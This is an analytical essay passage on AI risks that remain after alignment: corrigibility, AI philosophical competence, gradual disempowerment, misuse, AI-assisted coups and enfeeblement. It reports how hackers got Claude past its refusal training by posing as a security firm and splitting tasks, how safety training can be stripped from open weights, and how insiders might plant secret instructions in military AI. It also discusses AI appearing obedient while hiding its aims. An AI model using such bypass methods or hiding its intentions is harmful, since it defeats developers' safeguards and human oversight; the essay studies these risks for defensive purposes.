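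Dickens asks whether an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems for us and answers with a flat no. The fork between locked-in values and corrigibility supports a narrower claim. Moral philosophy can't wait if the superintelligence's values are locked in, and misuse can't wait if it is corrigible. But a corrigible superintelligence with decent owners could still help with unemployment, and its owners could put off most of moral philosophy until they had it. The fork does rule out working on alignment alone and leaving everything else for later.

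### An AI that only a legitimate process can correct

Another reader called the fork a false dichotomy. A superintelligence could refuse to help with power grabs or other awful acts, but allow changes to its values when a legitimate process supports them and many stakeholders approve. Society could then correct the AI, but no small group could use it as a weapon. The reader thought such an AI might let people deal with the remaining problems as they arose, though this reader, too, favoured a pause or at least a significant slowdown.

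Dickens replied that either the AI has some locked-in values or it is fully corrigible, and that "don't let people do power grabs" is a locked-in value. The AI's designers would need to understand the consequences of that value very well, because they could never change it. He doubted that anyone knows how to lock in that one value and leave everything else open. He also drew on Max Harms, who argues that pure corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values, because a nearly corrigible AI fails gracefully, while one with nearly the right values could be catastrophic.

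Dickens is right that the middle way locks something in, but it locks in only one rule about how to make changes, which is much less to get right than all of morality. Germany's constitution similarly forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or democracy and leaves nearly everything else to ordinary politics. One could even let the legitimate process amend the rule itself, so that nothing would be permanent, but then a group that captured the process could remove the protection.

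The bigger difficulty is that the AI would have to recognise whether a decision is legitimate. For example, it would have to judge whether a vote counts if most of the voters formed their opinions by talking to the AI. One participant in the discussion attributes a very strict standard to Vladimir Nesov, another writer on alignment, under which even showing people a list of possible values to choose from would make their choice illegitimate, unless they would have met the same list in a world without superintelligence or strong persuasion. Few real decisions would pass that test, so the designers would need a looser one, and choosing it is itself a philosophical problem.

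### Whether a superintelligence would be good at philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, doubts that a superintelligence would be good at such problems. The reader who thought alignment covers everything had said that a superintelligence would not make moral errors, because drawing correct inferences is what it does. Dai gave two answers to this under Dickens's post.

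One argument was that moral error doesn't require objective moral truth. Even if there are no facts about what everyone should value, there may be facts about how to turn emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences into a consistent set of preferences. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an AI can't act on those preferences until something breaks the circle, and each way of breaking it leads to a different choice. If an AI can do this conversion badly, it can also be wrong about what its owner would want on reflection, and then it isn't aligned in the fullest sense.

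Dai's other answer, which he considered more important, was that a superintelligence might be superhuman in most fields but still poor at philosophy. He had explained why in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, written when image generators produced beautiful landscapes but people with six fingers. Hands were difficult because they were rare and blurry in the training data and took many shapes. But the problem was fixable, because developers could photograph more hands, they understood anatomy, and anyone could spot a bad hand at a glance. Image generators later got much better at hands. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, but nobody can quickly produce more of them or state the method for doing philosophy well, and people disagree about which philosophy is good.

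A critic replied that people would notice if an AI were philosophically incompetent and wouldn't hand it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people could trust the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a computer had checked every step, and no such check exists for an argument about whether insects matter. Dai added that people might make permanent choices before philosophy caught up. For example, religious or political groups might lock in their current values to show their loyalty, or an AI optimised for persuasion might talk people into bad conclusions. He was less concerned about bad economic policy, because people can probably recover from it.

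In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog argues for optimism, giving odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so progress could be quick. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they came to know some philosophical truths, and AI developers can aim for philosophical skill directly. In one plan, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works as long as each generation can recognise philosophy better than its own. Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligences with different habits of reasoning, find out which habits do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the superintelligences with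 those habits the questions whose answers can't be checked.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that both plans could fail. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, and success in physics may not help correct a mistaken moral intuition. The 60% estimate covers what is possible in principle, not when it would happen. Deferral works only if the good philosophy arrives before anyone makes a permanent choice. Dickens expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy. If so, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come before AI had done the philosophy.

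In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be able to extend human concepts to new cases in the way people would endorse, and that making them disposed to do so is harder. He also thinks people need to take the next few steps well, not solve the philosophy of the whole future in advance. They could leave a question such as how to settle space until they have better AIs to consult.

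Carlsmith favours leaving a good deal to advanced AI, but makes an exception for the question of what counts as manipulation. Almost any advanced AI that people consult will be in a position to manipulate them, so it needs a sound grasp of what manipulation is from the beginning. People can't safely leave that question to an AI adviser, because they would have no way of knowing whether its answer was manipulative.

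Dai has since argued, in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, that alignment itself may hinder an AI's philosophical work. Nobody has settled what values are, he reasons, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. An AI with that uncertainty couldn't be sure that serving humans is right. Training it to serve them anyway may suppress its doubts, distort its reasoning about values, or teach it to hide what it thinks. Dai was unsure how much weight to give the argument. A commenter suggested having one system research philosophy while others act for people or follow instructions. That might avoid the conflict, though people would still have to decide whether to believe the research system's conclusions.

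### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that, unlike those discussed so far, requires neither a bad owner nor a bad philosopher. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it fail. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems stop needing people, and then people find it harder to steer them as well.

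In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour. People earn money by working, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. A company that lets AI make its decisions can act faster than one that waits for human approval, so competition pushes companies to delegate. As wages shrink, a smaller share of production is guided by what people want. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy does. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

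Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an idea can spread without benefiting its hosts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the whole process, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. But the paper's evidence is thin. It cites only a 2014 book chapter for the claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections.

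States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats people too badly loses revenue, and its police may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could supply the revenue, do the policing and administer the law. They compare such a government to *rentier states*, which get their revenue from oil or other resources and depend less on their citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar idea, which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse.

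Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems cannot be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence between them can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway governments and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for the economic loss, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

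None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone. Each company and ministry gains by delegating, while everyone shares the loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If a translator loses her clients to a colleague who uses an AI, that isn't an alignment failure, because the AI did what the colleague wanted.

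Kulveit and colleagues present an argument about incentives and do not measure any loss of influence. The stable labour share suggests, if anything, that the process had not got far when they wrote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. That is a significant assumption, because workers who are losing their jobs but can still vote might well interrupt that progress.

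### Being warned and being able to leave

The obvious reply is that people with aligned superintelligent advisers would foresee losing control. Before shareholders put an AI in charge of their company, they could ask whether they would still control the company in ten years. Ministers and voters could ask the same about a new law. If the answer was no, they would choose something else, because hardly anyone gives away power on purpose. On this view, people don't need to coordinate, since ordinary selfishness is enough. They could also have AIs represent them directly, which is one of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose. An aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and still leave its owners the final say over the proceeds.

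An aligned superintelligence might not solve the remaining problems, because people who understand a trap can't always escape it. For example, suppose two teams of humans and AIs are rivals. Team A tells its AIs to make the team as powerful as possible, and Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If that condition slows Team B down and the weaker team doesn't survive, the remaining team has no humans in charge. This could happen even if everyone on both teams understood it from the start. Similarly, a chief executive who slows down after reading a warning about the danger may lose the job to someone who doesn't. And if the remedy is a drastic change of government, an AI that strictly obeys the law might explain the problem but refuse to help.

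The disagreement is largely about how much keeping humans in charge holds back an economy, and for how long. Suppose Country A grows by 30% a year with everything delegated to AIs, while Country B grows by 27% because people still approve the important decisions. If they start level, Country A's economy is 1.6 times as large as Country B's after twenty years and 3.2 times as large after fifty. But if keeping humans in charge reduces Country B's output by 10% once, and it then grows as fast as Country A, it is still only 10% behind after fifty years. People who trust AI advisers expect something like the one-off loss, because they think that once AIs are reliably aligned, humans can set the goals and leave the AIs to act at full speed.

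Whether people who let AI run almost everything are still in charge depends on what they can change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Its definition of permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. So a country could hand almost everything to AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as its people could still take back control.

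Rivals do sometimes cooperate when warned of a danger in advance. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though each would have saved money by letting the others go first. But industry soon had affordable substitutes, and rivals might lose much more by giving up delegation to AI.

### A government that no longer needs its citizens

Consider a democracy in which AI does nearly all the work, including policing and defence. Every system is fully aligned with the elected government, and the government gets its revenue from AI companies. Citizens still vote, but no one needs their labour or taxes.

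Someone who trusts alignment can point out that treating these citizens well would be cheap. Suppose AI has multiplied the country's output by ten. If people consumed 70% of the old output, maintaining their standard of living would take 7% of the new output, and doubling it would take 14%. Ministers who care at all about their voters would surely pay that. AI advisers would also warn ministers that citizens were losing their leverage, and could draft a constitutional right to a share of the revenue. If the army's AIs obeyed only lawful orders, a minister could not use the army to cancel an election.

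Someone who doubts that an aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems can accept all the figures and still ask what happens if the ministers don't care. Citizens can't pressure them by striking, because nobody needs their work, or by withholding taxes, because they don't pay any. A loyal AI police force won't join their protests. If it is loyal to the ministers, it will enforce an order to cancel the election. A force loyal to the law will stop that order, but it won't stop a legislature from reducing people's rights through a series of legal amendments.

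This problem gets worse over time. If each new government had a 5% chance of being willing to end free elections for good, and nothing could stop a willing one, the chance that at least one of ten successive governments would do so would be about 40%. In the past, such a government would have needed the cooperation of many people. A rival country might also spend the 7% on growth or weapons, which would give even kind ministers a reason to cut it.

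The oil states are a mixed precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to give many of their citizens a comfortable life with little political power. When a state's revenue doesn't depend on its citizens' work, comfort without power may be a more likely outcome for them than poverty, and it is close to the milder version of disempowerment. Norway also has a large oil income and is a thriving democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. In line with that pattern, the paper mainly recommends that governments pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

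Full alignment doesn't protect the citizens in this case, because the AI is aligned with the government and not with them. But nothing forces the government to abandon them, and it might never do so if it entrenched their rights early, while it still needed their work and votes. An aligned AI could help write those protections, but it couldn't make the government want them once the government no longer needed its people.

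### What each side has to show

Anyone who thinks alignment would solve the remaining problems has to say what they mean by alignment. If they mean obedience, they have to explain who will give the orders and what will constrain that person. If they mean acting on people's considered values, they need a reason to think that AI can work out those values before anyone makes a permanent choice, and that somebody is building such an AI. To rule out gradual disempowerment, they also have to show that people can stay in charge without falling further behind every year.

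Those who think that the other problems would remain have to show that work done now would make a difference. In his companion post, Dickens, who shares their view, compares these problems to philosophical ones that have seen "depressingly little progress in 300 years", and he doesn't expect conventional research to solve them if transformative AI arrives within a decade. He would rather pause AI development to gain time. His doubts about research don't show that the problems can be left to a superintelligence, but they do mean that rejecting deferral is not enough to justify another research programme.

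They also have to explain how selfish, well-advised people would lose their power. Corruption and short-sightedness are not enough of an explanation, because they usually move power from some people to others. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could provide evidence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If companies that hand over those decisions keep outgrowing the ones that don't, the warning looks stronger. If the slower companies catch up once their owners have AI they can trust, the advisers may be enough to prevent the loss of power.

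## Does dangerous misuse require success first?

Misuse seems to belong under "after success" more naturally than any other danger, because an attacker needs a weapon that he can aim. Some people who worry mainly about losing control of AI conclude that nobody can turn a powerful AI on an enemy until somebody has worked out how to make it do what anyone wants. The reasoning runs:

1. Serious misuse requires an AI that does what the misuser wants.
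2. An AI that does what somebody wants is an aligned AI.
3. Therefore serious misuse requires alignment success.

The first premise holds except when someone wants destruction and doesn't much care what form it takes. In Forethought's paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect at least some people to misalign advanced AIs on purpose, as the creators of a program called ChaosGPT tried to do shortly after GPT-4 came out.

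The second premise is much weaker. Alignment has to be reliable to count as a success, but an AI that is far from reliable can still do what a criminal wants on a single task.

### Nobody can aim the rocket

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has explained its worries about AI with a story about a world that has rockets but no calculus or Newtonian physics. A sceptic in the story asks whether the fear is that ill-intentioned people will build the rockets. A researcher answers that this is not her worry at the moment, because Google, the American government and North Korea all have the same chance of landing on the Moon when none of them knows how to aim a rocket.

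Her answer is only about the chance of reaching the Moon, and she never claims that a badly aimed rocket is harmless.

MIRI still held this view of superintelligence in 2025. *The problem* separates choosing the right goal for an AI from getting any particular goal into it at all. Someone who wanted to misuse a superintelligence would need the second task solved just as much as someone with good intentions. The essay argues that developers are so far from solving it that they can't even cause a disaster by giving a superintelligence a foolish goal, because they can't yet make it pursue the goal they choose. On this view, it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds one, or a democracy or a dictatorship, because "the ASI has you" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) and the builder doesn't control it.

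MIRI's researchers do not extend this to weaker AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the institute's technical governance team, lists misuse as a catastrophic risk separate from loss of control. Barnett and Scher expect the danger from malicious actors to rise drastically if companies openly release highly capable models, partly because biological weapons look much easier to use than to defend against.

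They also rate both risks in four possible futures. They rate both as high if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. If the United States runs a single national project and races for superintelligence, they rate loss of control as high but misuse as low, because fewer people have access to the technology. In these ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, misuse depends mostly on who has access. A world that doesn't know how to align AI may or may not restrict access to it.

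Real rockets also did harm long before they could take people to the Moon. Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London in September 1944, almost twenty-five years before the first crewed Moon landing. Many came down miles from their targets, but London was so large that they still killed more than 2,500 people.

### How much obedience a misuser needs

Someone who wants a limited AI to do one harmful thing has several advantages over someone who wants to align a superintelligence. He can check the result and discard it if it's bad. The system probably can't deceive him over months or stop him from switching it off. He can also try again if it refuses. If a model complies with only one harmful request in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice the attempts won't be independent, and a company that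 notices them can close the account, but a safeguard that works nine times out of ten is still much weaker against repeated attempts than its success rate suggests.

*The problem* argues that many alignment difficulties will not appear in weaker systems, so people will have to solve them on the first critical try and may not get a second. The essay also describes how developers use long trial and error to make today's AIs appear obedient, which changes their behaviour without instilling the intended goals. That is bad news for anyone hoping to align a superintelligence, but a fraudster only needs an AI that behaves obediently, whatever its goals.

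Models can also learn to help before they learn to refuse. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe in *Safeguarding the safeguards* how OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. A tester who used the model between these stages reported that it did its best to satisfy every request, however "deranged or heinous". OpenAI never intended to release that version.

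The second stage is also fairly easy to undo. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and co-workers stripped most of the safety training from a large language model for a few hundred dollars on consumer-grade computers. This requires the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, but anyone can download the weights of an open model.

So people can already direct limited AI systems, and they gain this ability as a by-product of making AI useful. How much harm they can do with it also depends on how much the system adds to what they could have done alone, which can be little even if it follows instructions perfectly.

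### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this point. In this randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains.

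This is good evidence against the idea that those models could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. A chatbot doesn't give people physical skill, patience or the ability to tell when something has gone wrong. But only about nine people finished the full set of tasks, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate from 7% to 13%. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 (a large benefit).

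The trial was also limited to beginners. Someone with years of training might get more from the same model, because they can already do the laboratory work and lack only some piece of knowledge. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

Anthropic judges its newer models against two thresholds, a lower one for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

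Treating a model as past a threshold is partly a precaution, and it doesn't mean that anyone has counted the people who could now build a weapon. Still, both thresholds are based on how much a model could add to a person's abilities, regardless of whether anyone has solved alignment. Anthropic applies the lower one to a product it already sells.

### An espionage campaign

Computer crime needs no laboratory, so an obedient AI can do more of the work itself. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps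 four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into a small number of their targets.

Claude's training should have made it refuse. The hackers got around that training by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

People, not the AI, chose the targets, built the system that handed out the jobs and approved the most serious steps. Claude mostly ran ordinary security tools that anyone could obtain, so it contributed speed and labour more than new methods of attack. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, including the 80 to 90% figure, and a company that sells AI has some reason to make its product sound capable.

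Even after discounting heavily for that, the case counts against the view that misuse has to wait for alignment. Claude was not reliably doing what Anthropic intended, since it didn't refuse, and it was not reliably doing what the hackers intended either, since they couldn't trust its reports. The hackers could still get a good deal of work out of it because its alignment with its developer was incomplete.

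### When alignment helps the wrong person

Guest and colleagues explain when better alignment reduces misuse and when it doesn't. They judge alignment by the developer's intentions, not the user's, and call whoever the AI is aligned with its *principal*, an economics term for someone who delegates work to another. In the espionage case, the hackers were only users of Claude. Its principal, Anthropic, wanted it to refuse them, so a better-aligned model would have been harder for them to misuse.

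The *bad principal problem* arises when the principal wants to do harm. If a totalitarian government trains its own AI for mass surveillance, every improvement in alignment makes the system more useful to the government and less likely to cause an accident that hurts it, so misalignment gives everyone else some protection.

How often the problem arises depends on how hard it is to become a principal. When Guest and colleagues wrote, training one of the most powerful models cost tens of millions of dollars and took rare expertise, so few malicious groups could do it. But a group that steals or downloads a model's weights can retrain the model to serve its own ends at a tiny fraction of that price. Guest and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on keeping the weights of the most powerful systems from malicious groups than on stopping those groups from training their own. They listed four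 ways in which alignment work could backfire, in rough order of expected harm, and placed the bad principal problem last, though they did not attempt a rigorous ranking. They were confident that people could manage all four well enough for alignment work to do much more good than harm.

Another of the four, which they call the *dangerous valley*, affects even well-meaning developers. A company won't release a system that is likely to cause a disaster, because the company would suffer too. As alignment improves, the risk falls until releasing the system benefits the company. But the company would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will release the system before doing so is good for society.

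For example, suppose a company would gain 10 by releasing a system, and society as a whole, including the company, would gain 20. A disaster would cost society 1,000, of which the company would bear 100. The company will release the system once the chance of disaster falls below 10%, but society gains only if the chance is below 2%. If researchers reduce the chance from 20% to 5%, the company will release a system it would otherwise have withheld, and society will take on an expected loss of 50 for a gain of 20. Further work that reduced the chance to 1% would make the release worthwhile. On this account, the risk of misuse can be greatest when alignment is half-finished, which is roughly the opposite of a risk that begins with success.

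### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further than Guest and colleagues. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he says he believes that much alignment work, including that of many people at OpenAI and Anthropic, has made catastrophe more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen's argument assumes that superintelligence already exists. Such a system would understand nature very deeply, and people can use deep understanding for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also contributed to nuclear weapons. He asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a technology so cheap and easy to make that a small group could use it to kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Nobody knows of a recipe yet,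 but a superintelligence might find in a few years what would have taken people centuries to discover.

Some people would want to use it. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI will increase what he calls the supply of apocalyptic competence.

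One could train an AI to refuse such people, but Nielsen thinks this is unstable. Understanding reality is a clear goal that everyone can pursue, whereas the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge is a matter of opinion, and armies, open-source developers and idealists will all draw it in different places. Even if one company's superintelligence refuses every dangerous request, another group will use many of the same techniques to build one that doesn't.

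Alignment makes AI easier to sell. Early chatbots were often offensive. Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race for superintelligence. Nielsen compares the researchers to a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics, notices that her arms are weak and makes arm strength her goal. The training helps for a while, then makes her a worse swimmer. He thinks people have similarly confused controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it.

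He rejects two common readings of his position: that rogue AI won't happen, and that he is worried about misuse instead. If a technology can destroy civilisation, it hardly matters to the victims whether a person or a machine sets it off.

Nielsen himself gives what he considers the best reply, which is that societies have usually let people innovate and then dealt with problems as they came up, through laws, police, inspections and treaties, and that they would now have AI to help them. He agrees that this will work well at first, but he doubts it will cope with sudden jumps, which can surprise even the best-informed people. For example, Admiral Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and chaired the American Joint Chiefs, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

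Nielsen's case is weaker on how much alignment work speeds up AI development. Chatbots might have become polite a year or two later by some other method, and the investment would have arrived then. If so, alignment researchers left the world a year or two less to prepare but gave it some protection against rogue AI, which could be a good trade. Nielsen's essay doesn't estimate the delay, which would be very hard to do.

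Because he assumes superintelligence from the start, he can't show that catastrophic misuse comes before capability success. He does give a reason to think that alignment success would not end the danger and that misuse doesn't require alignment success either, since the group to worry about would be the one with the fewest scruples.

### Coups before takeovers

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could use AI to seize power before AIs could seize it for themselves, because a takeover must be easier if the AIs are helping willing humans who already have a lot of power. A general starts with soldiers, passwords, legal authority and subordinates who are used to obeying him, while a rogue AI would have to acquire all of these without anyone noticing.

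Let H be the lowest level of AI ability at which some group of people could use AI to take over a country, and let A be the lowest level at which AIs could take over the same country without willing human help. Any plan that works without helpers is still available when there are helpers, so H cannot be higher than A, and it is lower if the helpers add anything.

That settles which comes first, but the length of the gap also depends on how fast AI improves. If A is eight times H and AI ability doubles every year, there are three years in which people could carry out such a coup but a rogue AI could not. If ability doubles every month during an intelligence explosion, there are only three months, and preparing the coup would take up some of that time.

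MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways in which plotters could gain control of an automated army. An insider could plant secret instructions in the systems before anyone deploys them. A foreign power could hack the systems, and a successful attack could give it control of the army, not just disable it. If AI and robots made industrial growth fast enough, a leading AI company might build a force from nothing. Most of these routes need AI that carries out military orders competently, which is a demanding requirement, but they don't need AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

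The plotters do need obedient AI. A system that refuses to take part in a coup is no use to them, however capable it is, so a company that trained its models to refuse, and protected that training from tampering by its own staff, could delay the danger well past H. But this obedience is a weaker requirement than successful alignment, because the systems only have to follow orders until the coup is over. If they later turn out to have other aims, the country will have had a coup and will then face a rogue AI that already runs its army.

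The comparison works best when both takeovers have the same target. Taking over one country is much easier than taking over the world, which is what people who fear AI takeover usually have in mind. A coup in a small state might be possible decades before a global takeover, with or without AI. But if the leading AI company is in that country, the plotters would also control the next generation of systems, including any later superintelligence that could have restored the balance of power.

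### Whether misuse could be existential

People who put alignment first can accept nearly all of this and still think misuse is a lesser problem, because espionage and fraud do not end civilisations and humanity has recovered from terrible epidemics. To kill everyone, someone misusing AI would need an extraordinarily capable system, and a system that capable would be dangerous even in the hands of someone who meant well. So by the time misuse threatens extinction, misalignment does too.

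On present evidence, the first half of this is right. Nothing in the laboratory trial or the espionage campaign came close to causing extinction. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand for disasters that might kill "only" hundreds of millions of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared for it, but that would still leave survivors.

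Coups are the exception, because a group that took control of a leading country and its AI might keep power indefinitely without killing many people, and it could take control with AI of intermediate ability. Whether this counts as existential depends on the definition. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the word and ask whether a development changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. A regime that permanently seized even 1% of all resources could meet that standard.

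The second half of the objection is true, but misuse still adds to the total risk when it arises at the same time as misalignment. If misalignment has a 30% chance of destroying civilisation during some period and misuse has an independent 10% chance, civilisation has a 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, chance of surviving both. Eliminating misuse alone would raise this to 70%, a gain of seven points. If alignment had already been solved, eliminating misuse would raise the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, a gain of ten points, so work on misuse becomes more valuable as the risk from misalignment falls.

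The same calculation explains why MIRI gives misuse so little attention. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. At 90%, civilisation has a 9% chance of surviving both dangers, and eliminating misuse raises that to 10%. Anyone who believes this figure has a good reason to put misuse second. But that reason depends on expecting alignment to fail, so people who think it will probably work out should be among those most worried about misuse.

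We can also use these figures to test Nielsen's fear that alignment makes things worse. With the original 30% and 10%, solving alignment raises the chance of survival from 63% to 90% if the misuse risk stays the same. Better-aligned AI in the hands of bad principals might raise that risk, but it would have to rise from 10% to more than 37% to leave the world less safe than before. Such an increase is possible in a vulnerable world, but it would be large. Partial alignment, however, might reduce the misalignment risk only a little while adding to the misuse risk.

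The two dangers may also arrive separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of a loss of control only weakly plausible, and recommends analysing loss of control separately from misuse. The paper also warns that nobody has tested alignment techniques enough under long-term autonomy, so the weak evidence of danger does not show that these systems are safe.

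The two dangers may also require different abilities. A rogue AI has to plan over long periods, hide its intentions and acquire resources. An AI that helped someone design a weapon might need only deep knowledge of one science. Skilled people would still have to do the physical work, and the trial with novices suggests that much of the difficulty lies there. But if such a narrow system did bring an extinction-level weapon within reach of a competent group, it would have no hidden aims for alignment researchers to find.

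## Losing understanding of what AI does, and when it begins

People misuse AI on purpose, but hardly anyone sets out to stop understanding things. They stop because something else does the work well enough, so losing understanding looks like a problem for after AI has fully succeeded, when people can trust it.

"Losing understanding" can refer to at least four losses. A person can lose a skill, or never learn it, because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. A society can lose shared knowledge if fewer people find things out and tell others, even while each person gets good answers. People can fail to understand a result AI produces, such as a proof or a new drug. They can also fail to understand the AI itself, so that they can't explain what it did or predict what it will do next.

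Any of these losses can happen without the others. A doctor who has lost the skill of spotting growths in the bowel may still know exactly how the detection software works. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, a computer checked more cases than anyone could check by hand, but it ran an ordinary program that people had written and could read. So the losses may begin at different times and require different kinds of AI.

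### Russell on enfeeblement

The last chapter of Russell's *Human Compatible*, "Problem Solved?", covers what could still go wrong if people learned to control AI. One such problem is what he calls *enfeeblement*. Wiblin's introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview also places it after AI already does what its owner wants. Once AI is better than humans at every task, people may delegate everything to it. Children who never expect to need a job may then not learn enough to work out what they want the AI to do.

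Russell argues that the culture of learning could decay quickly if machines remove the need for competent people. He estimates that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. They did it because otherwise "things just completely fall apart". Grades and Nobel prizes reward learning too, but he thinks societies developed such rewards mostly because they needed competent people. He illustrates this decay with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people pass the time listening to lectures.

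Wiblin objected that people also learn out of curiosity, and that AI could make learning very entertaining. Russell answered that scientific curiosity isn't natural but emerged over thousands of years of culture. He said that children who grow up in the wild without human company don't write poetry or try to learn physics. This is weak evidence, because these children lack language and companions as well as incentives. People with inherited money are a better comparison. Charles Darwin never needed a salary, and he worked hard at science for decades. But most heirs don't do this, and Darwin grew up among people who had to learn things for a living. Russell is worried about the great majority of people, so a few curious ones would not resolve his concern.

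Wiblin also wondered whether it would be so bad to hand everything over and throw parties. Russell replied that people are extremely adaptable, and that what they find fulfilling depends on the society they grow up in. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, people bred as organ donors come to accept their fate. If people can adapt even to that, their contentment doesn't show that nothing has gone wrong.

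Russell expects a properly designed AI to help, because people don't want to be feeble in the long run. An AI that served their preferences would therefore sometimes refuse to do things for them, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. This is another version of the hope that alignment solves the remaining problems, and it works if everyone's AI considers their long-term preferences. But unlike a child, who can't switch parents, someone whose AI tells them to do their own accounts can switch to one that will do them.

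Complete enfeeblement requires nearly full success, because AI must do almost all useful work reliably enough to keep society running. But the incentive argument also applies to individual skills. If people learn a skill because they need it, they can stop learning it as soon as they no longer do. Calculators, for example, removed most of the reason to practise long division, although they can do little besides arithmetic.

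### Wiener's warning

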